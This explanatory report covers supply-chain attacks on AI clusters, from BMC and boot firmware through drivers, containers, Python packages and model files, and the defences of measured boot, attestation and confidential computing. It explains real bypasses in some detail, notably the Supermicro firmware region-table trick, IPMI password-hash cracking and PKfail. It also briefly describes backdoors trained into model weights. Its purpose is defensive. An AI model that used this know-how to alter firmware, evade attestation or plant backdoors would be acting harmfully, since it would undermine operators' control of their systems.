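# Supply-chain attacks on AI computing: firmware, drivers, software libraries and model files

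## What an AI cluster runs and where outside code enters

An AI cluster is a group of servers connected by fast networks so that they can train or run one large model together. Each server has several graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips. The cluster's operator writes only a small share of the code on it. The rest comes from chip makers, server makers, Linux distributors, volunteers who maintain software libraries, and strangers who publish trained models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker alters an outside component before the target receives it, and the target then installs the attacker's code itself, often through a routine update.

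MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines the attack as tampering with products, or with their delivery, before the final consumer receives them. Attackers might, for example, compromise development tools, source-code repositories or update servers, or intercept a shipment. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), from the US cyber-security agency CISA, uses a narrower definition, in which an intruder breaks into a software vendor's network and adds malicious code before the vendor ships its product. Its main example is SolarWinds, which makes IT-management software. Intruders reached the company's build server and planted a backdoor, a hidden way in, which many customers installed with ordinary updates. The intruders then followed up only at the victims they wanted. MITRE's definition suits AI clusters better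 because much of their code comes from people who have no vendor network to break into.

An accidental flaw in someone else's code is not a supply-chain attack, and an attacker still has to find and reach a machine with the flawed version. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, describes both kinds of problem in one case study. Several major AI frameworks had critical flaws through which attackers could steal access tokens or run code remotely. In a separate supply-chain attack in 2024, somebody tampered with a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed a cryptocurrency miner.

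Stealing an operator's password and logging in is also ordinary intrusion. But an attacker who steals a library maintainer's password can publish an altered version of the library and reach everyone who installs it. CISA also distinguishes supply-chain attacks from those in which the intruder breaks into a weaker outside firm and uses that firm's existing connection to the target.

A downloaded model file can carry a hidden behaviour or a program. Someone can train a hidden behaviour into a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that it responds normally until a particular phrase appears. This behaviour changes the model's output but runs no code on the host, so it cannot open a file or a network connection on the server unless someone has connected that output to tools that can. A model file may also contain a program that runs when a server loads it, which gives the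 attacker access to the server. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* lists the model itself among the things an attacker may alter, along with hardware, data and AI software. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) separates vulnerabilities embedded in model files from manipulated weights and training data. The two threats also need different defences, because a file format that holds only numbers keeps programs out but does not remove a trained-in behaviour.

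### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed calculation produces from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 64 characters long whether the file holds one page or a terabyte, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. An engineer who notes a library's hash in March and gets a different one from the same download in April knows that the file has changed, but the hash doesn't show whether the March file was sound. The Australian Signals Directorate makes the same point about datasets, explaining that such a check compares the file with its source and misses anything that happened before publication.

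A signature also shows who approved a file. The supplier signs the file's hash with a key it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. For instance, a GPU maker can sign each firmware version and build the public key into the GPU, which then rejects firmware altered after signing. CISA describes code signing as a check on who wrote the code and whether it is intact, but signing does not check what the code does. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that an attacker inside a release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes software, gets valid signatures on malicious code because the legitimate system produced it.

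### One training job, from power-on to checkpoint

Privilege is what a piece of code is allowed to do on the machine where it runs. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and devices, and it returns an error if an ordinary program tries to open another user's private file. Code running inside the kernel is not subject to this check, because the kernel itself enforces it. Firmware, the software stored on a device, starts before the kernel or runs beneath it, and the kernel can do little to inspect it.

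The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board, runs its code first. It works even while the server is off, and administrators can use it remotely to turn the server on or off, monitor it and reflash its firmware. For the DGX H100, an NVIDIA server with eight GPUs, NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* describes two ways to install new firmware, over the network through the BMC or from the operating system, and one file can list several servers to update. The boot firmware, which many people still call the BIOS, runs next. It prepares the processors and memory and then loads the operating system, so altered boot firmware can tamper with the kernel before the kernel's own protections start.

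NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists some two dozen separately versioned items in the server, including drives and power supplies. Besides NVIDIA, it names eight companies that make parts: Broadcom, Astera Labs, Intel, Samsung, Micron, Kioxia, Delta and LiteOn. A customer who buys the machine from a single supplier therefore runs firmware on parts from at least nine companies. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* describes a single package that updates all the components on the GPU tray in parallel. Equipment outside the server has its own firmware too. NVIDIA's manual for NVLink switches, which connect GPUs to one another, lists boot firmware and separate firmware for the switch's own BMC and programmable chips.

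GPU and network-card firmware runs on the card, not the main processor, but the cards handle data an attacker would want. The GPU holds the model's weights during training, and the network card carries training data and intermediate results between servers. Both can also read and write the host's memory directly, within any limits the operator has set. MITRE's companion entry on hardware, *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), warns that firmware altered before delivery may be hard to detect and can give the attacker a high degree of control.

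Firmware changes slowly. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists six releases, about one every three months from April 2025 to July 2026 if their version numbers are read as dates. Updating from the previous release to the March 2026 one takes 63 to 85 minutes for the processor tray and another 12 for the GPU tray, and some parts must be fully disconnected from mains power before the new version takes effect. Operators therefore have a reason to delay updates. They also depend heavily on the maker's signature because they seldom have the source code to read.

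The kernel starts next and loads the GPU driver, the software through which programs use the GPU. Part of the driver runs inside the kernel, with the kernel's privilege. The Linux distributor supplies the kernel and the GPU maker supplies the driver, and both issue fixes every few weeks or months. An operator can configure the kernel to refuse unsigned drivers, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises. A cluster may also run outside antivirus, IT-management or remote-access software. CISA says such software commonly needs elevated privilege, and that customers often accept the default settings without looking further.

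The training program usually arrives in a container image, a packaged file system that holds the program and its libraries. The server runs the image as a container, which has its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel. Two teams can therefore use different versions of PyTorch, a common training library, on one server without conflict. Most teams start from a base image, such as one from NVIDIA's NGC registry, and add to it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a patch to an NGC image changes training jobs and serving systems at the same time, and that no single list covers everything in a finished image. An image's name doesn't guarantee its contents either. MITRE's *Container Registry* describes how an attacker can overwrite an existing name or tag, so that people and automated systems may download the attacker's image instead.

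The container holds the Python packages. A dependency is a component that a program needs to run, and a transitive dependency is one that it needs only because another dependency does. Installing `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, also installs `urllib3` and `certifi`, although nobody on the team chose them. Cesarano and Monperrus measured 48 open-source projects that span the life of an AI system from data collection to serving. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 transitive packages, with about 392 million lines of code. One training job uses only part of that, but even a tenth would be 39 million lines, far more than an operator could review. PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, accepts new versions at any hour without reviewing them first.

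Many jobs then load a starting model, trained by someone else, from a hub such as Hugging Face. The download can include configuration files and program code as well as weights, and some file formats, such as Python's pickle, allow code to run while the file loads. That code has all the privileges of the training job.

The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, to shared storage. Other jobs will load it, which makes the operator a supplier too. A hash can be used to check that nobody has altered the checkpoint since it was saved but, as Cesarano and Monperrus stress, it gives no information about how the training went. Two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, because the order of GPU operations varies and rounding depends on that order. An operator therefore can't verify a run by repeating it on clean machines and comparing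 hashes.

The firmware intervals in the table below are based on NVIDIA's release list for the DGX H100. The other intervals and the checks reflect common practice, which varies between operators.

| Layer | Who supplies the code | Privilege | How often it changes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller (BMC) | Server maker | Controls power and firmware, even with the server off | About every three months | The board, by signature; the operator compares version numbers |
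| Boot firmware | Server maker | Runs before the kernel and can alter it | About every three months | The board, by signature |
| GPU, switch and network-card firmware | Chip and card makers, often through the server maker | Controls the device; may reach host memory | Every few months | The device, by signature |
| Kernel and GPU driver | Linux distributor; GPU maker | Full control of the operating system | Every few weeks or months | The installer, by signature; the kernel, if the operator requires signed drivers |
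| Container image | GPU maker, other publishers and the operator's own staff | That of the job; shares the host's kernel | With every rebuild, often weekly | The operator, if it fixes the image's hash or scans the contents |
| Python packages | Many separate maintainers | That of the job: its data, weights and credentials | Daily, across the whole set | The installer, by hash; few people read the code |
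| Starting model | Anyone with a model-hub account | That of the job, if the file can run code | Once per project or so | The hub's scanners; the operator, through its choice of file format |

Components further down the table have more suppliers, change more often and run with less privilege. The lower privilege offers limited protection, because a training program must be able to read the data and the weights, and it often holds storage credentials as well. A malicious package inside the program can copy all of these without reaching the kernel. An attacker who alters firmware is more likely to want concealment, or a foothold that survives reinstalling the operating system.

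### What an attacker stands to gain

Credentials are the easiest thing to steal because they are only a few lines of text. In early 2026, an altered release of LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to different model providers, sent cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and cluster secrets to its attackers, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. Attackers can also use stolen credentials to start another attack. MITRE calls a compromise "second-order" when the attacker uses access from one supply-chain attack to alter another component, and so reaches more victims.

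Model weights are worth far more and are harder to move. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, puts the investment behind frontier weights at hundreds of millions of dollars and describes the files as very large. Thieves could send them out through the main network, the management network or a covert channel. The BMC, in the lowest layer of the table, sits on the management network, so a compromised BMC could give thieves a way to get the weights out.

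Some attackers just want computing time. The miner in the 2024 library needed no secrets, only processors that someone else was paying for. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI software, identifies the same loss as a result of leaving a model server open without a password.

Sabotage is harder to recognise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the sabotage or poisoning of training runs among the threats that states and insiders pose to facilities. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a driver update can alter how training converges merely by changing how the arithmetic is done. An attacker could presumably do the same on purpose, and the victim would struggle to tell the sabotage from the instabilities that occur in large training runs anyway.

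An attacker may also want only a way to return later. CISA notes that intruders who lose access can regain it through the compromised vendor's software. Cleaning the affected servers is then not enough, because the next update may let the intruder back in.

### Why identical machines raise the stakes

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, divides an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, management and outside access. Fast links connect the accelerators within a rack and the servers across racks, and layered storage supplies the data. Operators keep the computing servers nearly identical because one slow machine can delay a job running on thousands.

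This design makes it easier for an attacker to reach many machines. A training job starts the same container image on every server it uses, so a malicious library in the image runs on all of them at about the same time, and the attacker doesn't need to break into a second machine. The attack can also spread to later jobs through shared storage, because a server that can overwrite a dataset or a checkpoint can affect whatever loads it next. The tools in the management zone can send the same firmware to a whole row of machines.

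Uniformity also helps defenders. If a thousand servers should carry the same firmware, the operator needs only one list of expected hashes, and a single altered server stands out. The comparison fails when the altered file came from the supplier, because then all thousand servers match.

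## Compromised firmware in servers, management controllers and accelerators

To put altered firmware in a server, an attacker has to get past the checks in the update process or reach the hardware before its owner does. Security researchers have defeated several of those checks since 2024, in one case on a server sold for AI training. There is much less public evidence that attackers have done the same, and nobody has publicly confirmed a firmware implant (malicious code hidden in firmware) in an AI cluster.

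### How new firmware reaches the flash chip

Firmware sits in flash memory, a small chip on the board that keeps its contents without power. To update it, the maker builds and signs a file called an image. The operator downloads the image, logs in to the BMC and uploads it, usually over a separate management network. The two common protocols for this work are IPMI, whose login method dates from 2004, and Redfish, its web-based successor.

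The BMC then decides whether to accept the image. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, a study from the firmware-security company Binarly, describes the check on boards from Supermicro, a large maker of GPU servers. The BMC takes the public key from the firmware it is already running and the signature from the new image. It also reads a table inside the image that lists the image's regions, such as the bootloader and the kernel, and shows which ones the signature covers. It joins those regions end to end and computes a single hash:

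h = SHA-512(R₁ ‖ R₂ ‖ … ‖ Rₙ)

Here R₁ to Rₙ are the signed regions and ‖ means joining one to the next. If the signature matches h, the BMC writes the image to flash and restarts. Some boards also have a root of trust, a protected component that checks at least part of the firmware again each time the BMC starts.

An attacker who steals the maker's secret key can sign any image, and the BMC will accept it. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ stole two expired NVIDIA certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals soon used them to sign malware, although the certificates were not valid for GPU firmware. A faulty signature check can also accept an image that the maker never signed, and a weak login can let an outsider start an update as an administrator. Someone who handles the board in a factory or warehouse can use inexpensive equipment to write directly to the flash chip. This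 bypasses the update check, so only a check at startup could catch the change.

Old firmware still has a valid signature after researchers find flaws in it. An attacker can therefore bring a flaw back by reinstalling the old version, unless the firmware blocks downgrades. Ivanov downgraded one Supermicro board from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33.

An implant survives reinstallation of the operating system because the installer rewrites the server's drives but not the board's flash. Even replacing the drives may not help, according to Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers*. An implant in the BMC can also infect the new system, since the BMC can attach a virtual disk and control how the server starts. A normal firmware update may not remove the implant either, because the BMC's own software performs the update, and altered software could skip the write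 and report success. An operator who suspects an implant should rewrite the flash with separate hardware or replace the board.

### Getting into the management controller

Many server makers buy their BMC software, MegaRAC, from the American firmware company AMI. In March 2025 Eclypsium, which sells firmware-security tools, disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC (CVE-2024-54085) that allows an attacker to log in without a password. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* explains that Redfish can accept requests from the server's own operating system without a password. MegaRAC judged where a request came from by reading an address in its header, which the sender can write. An outsider who supplied the right internal address could create an administrator account.

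The attacker needs no account, only a network path to the Redfish interface or access from the server itself. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on a physical HPE Cray XD670, a server with eight NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs that HPE sells for training large models. It tested an Asus server only in an emulator, and for an ASRockRack device it only read the code. It also found about 1,000 potentially vulnerable systems on the public internet but did not establish how many had GPUs. AMI supplies more than a dozen manufacturers, so more server models are probably affected.

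At disclosure, Eclypsium knew of no attacks that used the flaw. On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. US federal agencies had until 16 July to apply a fix, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. BeyondMachines found no public details of the attackers, their methods or the scale of the attacks. The listing doesn't establish that the attackers reached an AI server or altered any firmware.

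Attackers can often get into a baseboard management controller (BMC) without finding a new flaw. When a user begins to log in over IPMI 2.0, the BMC sends back a hash computed from the account's password before it has authenticated the user. An attacker can request that hash once and then test password guesses on their own computers, with no failed logins for the operator to notice. Researchers have known about this since 2013, and no patch exists because the weakness is part of the protocol.

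In May 2026, the security company Lava found 36,872 baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that answered IPMI requests on the public internet, of which 24,650 disclosed password hashes before login, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Lava judged that more than 30% of the hashes came from passwords that an attacker could recover with common word lists or by trying predictable factory formats.

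Supermicro gives each server its own factory password, which is always ten capital letters long, so there are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) cites an estimate that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour, which is about 39 billion guesses a second. Lava tested two neighbouring addresses at an American company that rents out GPU servers and recovered both factory passwords. It stopped there and told the company, which closed the exposure. Outsiders could have taken over servers at the company, though the researchers reported no sign that anyone had. Changing the factory passwords and blocking IPMI from the internet would have prevented such a takeover.

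In August 2026, HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 more BMC flaws across eight vendors, most of them still unpatched. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports his estimate that attackers could now easily take over about a third of the BMCs on internal networks, up from 12% before his findings. One flaw is in the login code of OpenBMC, an open-source project that several makers use in their products. It runs on Supermicro's newest servers and on NVIDIA's BlueField, a network card with its own processors that many AI clusters use. runZero (2026) also lists AMI's MegaRAC among the affected software.

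Keeping BMCs on a private network is sensible, but attackers may still be able to reach them from the server itself. On many servers, a program with full control of the operating system can send commands to the BMC through an internal channel without a password. A malicious package in a training job could use this channel if it first escaped its container and gained that control. Operators can turn the channel off where they don't need it.

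### An altered image that passes the signature check

A BMC administrator can start an update, but the new image must still pass a signature check. On several Supermicro boards, an altered image could pass that check. NVIDIA's offensive security team, which attacks products to find their flaws, discovered the original problem, and Supermicro published a patch in January 2025. The team also examined a BMC firmware package common in data centers and, without access to its source code, found 18 flaws and built nine working exploits.

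The Supermicro flaw, CVE-2024-10237, came from the table of regions described above. The BMC used the table to determine which regions the signature covered, but the table was part of the image being checked. Suppose the maker has signed regions A, B and C. An attacker copies the genuine C into blank space in the image, changes the table to point to the copy, and replaces the original C with malicious code. The BMC hashes A, B and the copy of C, gets the expected result and accepts the image. After the restart, it runs the malicious code because it still starts C from the original location.

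Supermicro needed three attempts to fix this. Its first patch restricted where regions could sit, but Binarly's researchers bypassed it by adding their own table, with a single permitted entry that covered all the genuine content (CVE-2025-7937). They also found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, on another board. The next patches required at least one entry in the table to cover the table's own location, and the researchers met that condition with a one-byte entry. Supermicro released further patches in January 2026, which Ivanov (2026) examined in *Have you patched?* and judged sound. On one board, the BMC now requires the table it reads to be the one the signature covers.

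The root of trust didn't stop the attack on the board with CVE-2025-6198 because it checked only the bootloader, the small program that loads the kernel. Ivanov's team changed part of the BMC's kernel, installed the image and confirmed through the board's debugging pins that the altered kernel was running. An operator who sees "root of trust" on a specification sheet should therefore ask which parts of the firmware it checks. Ivanov also has reservations about the final patches, because Supermicro did not change its signing keys and, on this board, put the new check in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control of the BMC might get around it.

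An attacker needs administrative access to the BMC to install such an image directly. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* also describes an indirect route, in which the attacker tricks an administrator into installing it. Doing this, for example with a tampered copy on an unofficial download site, would be a supply-chain attack in the full sense. Comparing the file's hash with the one Supermicro publishes would reveal the change even where the faulty signature check accepts the file, but it would not stop an attacker who already has the BMC password and uploads the image directly.

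Ivanov tested two general-purpose server boards, the X12STW-F and the X13SEM-F, not Supermicro's eight-GPU training systems. He notes that a wide range of Supermicro products use the same kind of check as the X12STW-F, so GPU servers may well have had the flaw, but his tests don't show which. There is no public record of attacks. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) lists exploitation of CVE-2025-6198 as "none", and GCVE (2025) lists the same for CVE-2025-7937. The GCVE entry is dated 20 September 2025, four days before Binarly published its findings and demonstration images, so it is weak evidence of what attackers did afterwards.

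### Test keys in finished products

Under Secure Boot, a common standard, boot firmware starts an operating system loader only if a trusted key has signed it. The platform key is the master key. Whoever holds its secret half can approve a second set of keys, which control the lists of allowed and forbidden software.

AMI supplied its customers with sample boot firmware containing a test platform key, which it expected them to replace. The key's certificate included the words "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly found the test key in hundreds of products and named the problem PKfail. According to Binarly's *PKFAIL* (2024), the private key was among data leaked from a contract manufacturer that develops firmware for several brands, including American makers of business equipment. Binarly then searched a collection of tens of thousands of firmware images. Candid.Technology reports that more than 10% had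 an untrusted platform key, with release dates from May 2012 to June 2024.

To exploit PKfail, an attacker needs the leaked key and privileged access to the machine, according to Techzine. With both, they can add their own key to the trusted list and run a malicious loader before the operating system starts. PKfail does not let them install altered firmware, because Secure Boot checks what the firmware loads, not the firmware itself. The loader is normally stored on a drive, so wiping the drive removes it, but the attacker's key stays in the board's flash and would let them install another loader if they regained access.

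Binarly's figures cover the whole computer market and don't count AI servers separately. Operators can check for a test key by reading the name on the platform key's certificate, and can replace the key without changing the hardware. By contrast, Intel's Boot Guard checks the boot firmware using a key hash that the manufacturer burns permanently into the hardware, so the owner can't easily make the machine stop trusting a leaked key. Binarly (2025) still found firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys two years after leaks at the PC makers MSI and LCFC.

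### Servers that pass from one customer to the next

Companies that train models often rent bare-metal servers, which are whole physical machines with no provider software between the customer and the hardware. Only one customer uses a server at a time, but Eclypsium points out that it could pass through dozens of "owners", each with direct control of the hardware. If one of them alters the firmware and the provider wipes only the drives, the next customer gets the altered firmware.

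Eclypsium tested this in 2019 on IBM's SoftLayer cloud, which used Supermicro servers that the team's earlier research had shown to be vulnerable, according to TechRadar's *Researchers compromise bare-metal cloud servers*. The researchers rented a server, changed a single bit of its BMC firmware, added a BMC account and returned the machine. When they rented the same server again, the account was gone but the changed bit was still there, a weakness they named Cloudborne. The change was harmless, so the test showed that an implant could persist without putting one on a machine that other customers might use.

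IBM accepted the finding. Its notice, reproduced in Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019), says the problem affected some server models at IBM and other cloud providers. IBM began reflashing the BMC firmware before giving a server to a new customer, even if the firmware already reported the current version. According to The Register (2019), IBM also began erasing the BMC's logs and generating new passwords, and it found no sign of malicious use.

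Amazon says its Nitro system uses a separate chip to block customers' attempts to change server firmware, and Oracle says its cloud uses separate hardware to wipe and reinstall firmware between customers. Separate hardware is better than a normal BMC update because it doesn't depend on software that the last customer may have altered. But customers mostly have to trust these descriptions, and outsiders can't easily tell what smaller GPU-rental companies do.

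Providers can also block customers from the BMC, but the software that enforces the restriction may have flaws. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026), published that July, describes such a flaw in Ironic, open-source software for managing bare-metal servers. A malicious user with permission to deploy a server through Ironic could send raw commands to that server's BMC. The notice does not report any attacks that used the flaw.

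The management network may connect servers rented by different customers. Express Computer warns that an attacker with one compromised BMC could, in theory, use this network to reach other customers' machines. A customer choosing a provider can ask whether it separates customers on that network and what it uses to rewrite firmware between rentals. Attestation, in which a device reports signed measurements of its own firmware, would let the customer check some of this directly.

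### Attacks on record

The best-documented BMC implant is iLOBleed, a rootkit (malware built to hide itself) in the firmware of iLO 4, an older HPE management controller. Help Net Security notes that earlier research tied it to destructive attacks on servers. The Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported in 2021 that the rootkit blocked firmware updates while making them appear to succeed, and repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. Nobody has linked iLOBleed to AI clusters, but it shows that attackers have used BMC implants in real attacks.

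Lava also found an exposed iLO 4 login page with a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin. Someone had evidently reached the management interface and changed its text, but Lava could not confirm that they had encrypted any data, and a changed login page does not prove that they altered the firmware.

The lack of a confirmed implant in an AI cluster is only weak evidence that none exists. Ordinary security software runs in the operating system and can't inspect the BMC, and a cloud company that found an implant might not announce it. Attackers who only want credentials have easier options, such as a malicious Python package. Those who alter firmware probably want to stay hidden, so they are the least likely to appear in public reports.

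### Disputed hardware backdoors

An internal document from the US National Security Agency, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, described staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the equipment on to its buyers. The same method would work on servers, but there is much less evidence for allegations of tampering with specific server and AI hardware.

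In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards during manufacture. It said the chips communicated with the BMC and had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The article relied on unnamed officials and company insiders. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm to test a sample of its boards, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further allegations in 2021, which Supermicro again rejected.

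This kind of attack is technically possible, since a chip connected to the BMC's flash could change the firmware as the BMC reads it. But nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. An implant on machines at almost 30 companies should have left physical evidence for independent researchers to examine, so the lack of any is strong evidence against the story. A smaller operation is still possible, especially as Supermicro's tests covered only a sample.

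On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and said that American experts, whom it did not name, considered NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It gave no technical evidence. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, added that a built-in kill switch would create a weakness hackers could exploit.

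A US bill introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The bill gives Chinese buyers reason to worry about future chips, but it does not show that the H20 had a hidden function. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software that can help customers track where their GPUs are. NVIDIA said that customers would install the software themselves and that it could not shut a chip down.

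Buyers have no easy way to settle such a dispute. A signature on GPU firmware proves that NVIDIA approved it, which doesn't help someone who suspects NVIDIA itself or a government that might pressure the company. Independent researchers would need the firmware's source code, a way to confirm that the shipped version came from that source, and a way to inspect the chip. Even then, a hidden circuit among tens of billions of transistors could be very hard to find.

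## Measured boot and remote attestation

Measured boot lets an operator check what firmware a machine loaded without inspecting the firmware directly. As the machine starts, measured boot records a hash of each component before that component runs. The operator can later use another machine to compare this record with the expected one. Unlike secure boot, which stops code without a trusted signature from running during startup, measured boot doesn't block anything.

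Measured boot can reveal changes that secure boot allows. An old kernel with a known flaw will usually pass secure boot, but its hash differs from the current kernel's, so the measured-boot record changes. The record also changes if someone uses a leaked signing key, such as the PKfail test key, to make secure boot accept a malicious loader.

### How the record works

The hashes go into a register, a small store inside protected hardware such as a TPM, a security chip that most servers have. Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only ask the hardware to combine the current value with a new hash:

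new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ again means joining one value to the next. The register resets to zero only when the machine restarts.

Take a server that loads a bootloader A, a kernel B and a GPU driver C. The boot firmware measures A, then A measures B, and B measures C:

R₁ = H(0 ‖ H(A))

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(B))

R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(C))

Suppose an attacker replaces the kernel with a malicious version, B′. The bootloader hashes B′ before starting it, so the register already holds R₂′ = H(R₁ ‖ H(B′)) when B′ begins to run. B′ can record false hashes for everything loaded after it. For example, it could load a malicious driver and record the hash of the genuine one, but the register would then hold H(R₂′ ‖ H(C)), which differs from R₃ because R₂′ differs from R₂. To hide the change, the attacker would have to find a value x for which H(R₂′ ‖ x) =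 R₃. With SHA-256 that would take around 2²⁵⁶ guesses, far more than any computer could make.

The server also keeps a log of the individual hashes, so the operator can see which component changed. B′ can edit the log, but the edited entries no longer produce the value in the register.

Measured boot and remote attestation depend on the code that takes the first measurement. If an attacker can alter that code, it can record the hash of a clean copy, so chip designers put the code in read-only memory inside the chip. Measured boot also doesn't check what happens after software loads. If an attacker uses a flaw to take over the kernel an hour later, the recorded hash stays the same.

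### Checking a GPU server from another machine

A compromised server could report a clean server's register values, so in remote attestation the hardware signs the measurements with a key that ordinary software can't read. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes the attestation steps for H100-generation GPUs.

The verifier, a program the operator trusts, first generates a nonce, a random number it has never used before. Without a nonce, the server could resend a signed report from before the attack. The GPU driver passes the request to a processor on the GPU, which returns the measurements and the nonce with a signature. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the GPU's key up to NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA has not withdrawn any of them, and then checks the signature. Finally, it compares the measurements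 with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for each version of its firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results the operator receives, including whether the nonce and the measurements matched and which driver and firmware versions the GPU reported.

The operator can encrypt the model's weights and release the decryption key only to servers that pass attestation, or keep a server out of the cluster until it passes. *C8s* (2026), a security design for Kubernetes (software that assigns jobs to the machines in a cluster), takes the second approach and checks the GPU's evidence together with the CPU's.

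The forum user who wrote out the steps also found that the attestation check still passed after they loaded a modified driver into the operating-system kernel. The user had assumed that the reference values NVIDIA publishes for the "driver" were hashes of this kernel driver. A reply explained that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

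The CPU's attestation has to cover the kernel driver because the GPU's does not. It can do this, for example, by measuring the disk image that the server starts from. Intel describes two independent verifiers for a server with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, one run by each company. An operator who checks only the GPU result could miss a malicious driver on the same machine.

### SPDM, NVIDIA's service and Caliptra

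Many devices use the SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) standard for this exchange. It lets one component request another's certificates and signed measurements, and lets the two agree on keys for an encrypted session. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, describes how the driver and an H100-generation GPU use SPDM to establish a shared secret and derive from it the keys for all later traffic between them. A malicious kernel driver would therefore hold those keys, which makes the gap in GPU attestation more serious.

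SPDM support now extends well beyond the GPU. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists three generations of its ConnectX network cards, BlueField-3 and the chip for its sixth-generation NVLink switch. An operator still has to find out which of a server's other parts can report measurements, and whether anyone publishes reference values for them. The BMC needs particular attention because the CPU and GPU reports don't cover its firmware.

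NVIDIA offers one service that distributes reference values, another that reports whether a certificate is still valid, and a third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), that compares a GPU's measurements with the reference values. NRAS runs in the cloud and returns a signed token that other programs can check, so customers don't have to run a verifier themselves. Using it reduces privacy, because NVIDIA collects the IP address and the unique identity of each GPU. Customers can run a local verifier instead, but its reference values still come from NVIDIA.

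Most of the firmware that takes these measurements is closed. Caliptra, an attempt to open it up, is a root of trust that chip makers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other data-center chips to give them an identity, measured boot and attestation, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and hold the votes on major technical questions, according to the same source, but anyone can read the hardware design and firmware or use them in a product.

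According to the CHIPS Alliance, version 2.1 adds cryptography meant to withstand future quantum computers and lets a device's owner, as well as its maker, endorse its firmware. It also includes a key-management scheme for storage drives that lets a drive produce signed evidence that it has erased its data. This would help companies that rent the same server to one customer after another. In August 2026, the CHIPS Alliance (2026) was still preparing talks on attestation for packages that contain several chips, a common design in large accelerators.

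Caliptra's design is public, so outsiders can look for flaws in it, which they can't easily do with a maker's private root of trust. They still can't read the rest of the firmware that Caliptra measures, and the public design doesn't prove that a factory built a particular chip from it.

### What confidential computing adds, and what it costs

Attestation lets the operator check what a machine loaded. Confidential computing also restricts what the rest of the machine can do to a job. The CPU runs the job in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that virtual machine's memory with keys the host operating system never has. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extends the protection to the GPU by encrypting traffic between the CPU and GPU and blocking the host's access to the GPU's protected memory. Its newer Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt the NVLink traffic between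 GPUs.

Confidential computing makes some of the attacks in the previous section less useful. Someone who has taken over the host operating system, even through an altered BMC, should no longer be able to read the model's weights from memory. But confidential computing does little against a malicious Python package, because the package runs inside the protected machine. Attestation won't catch the package either if the operator had already installed it when recording the expected measurements.

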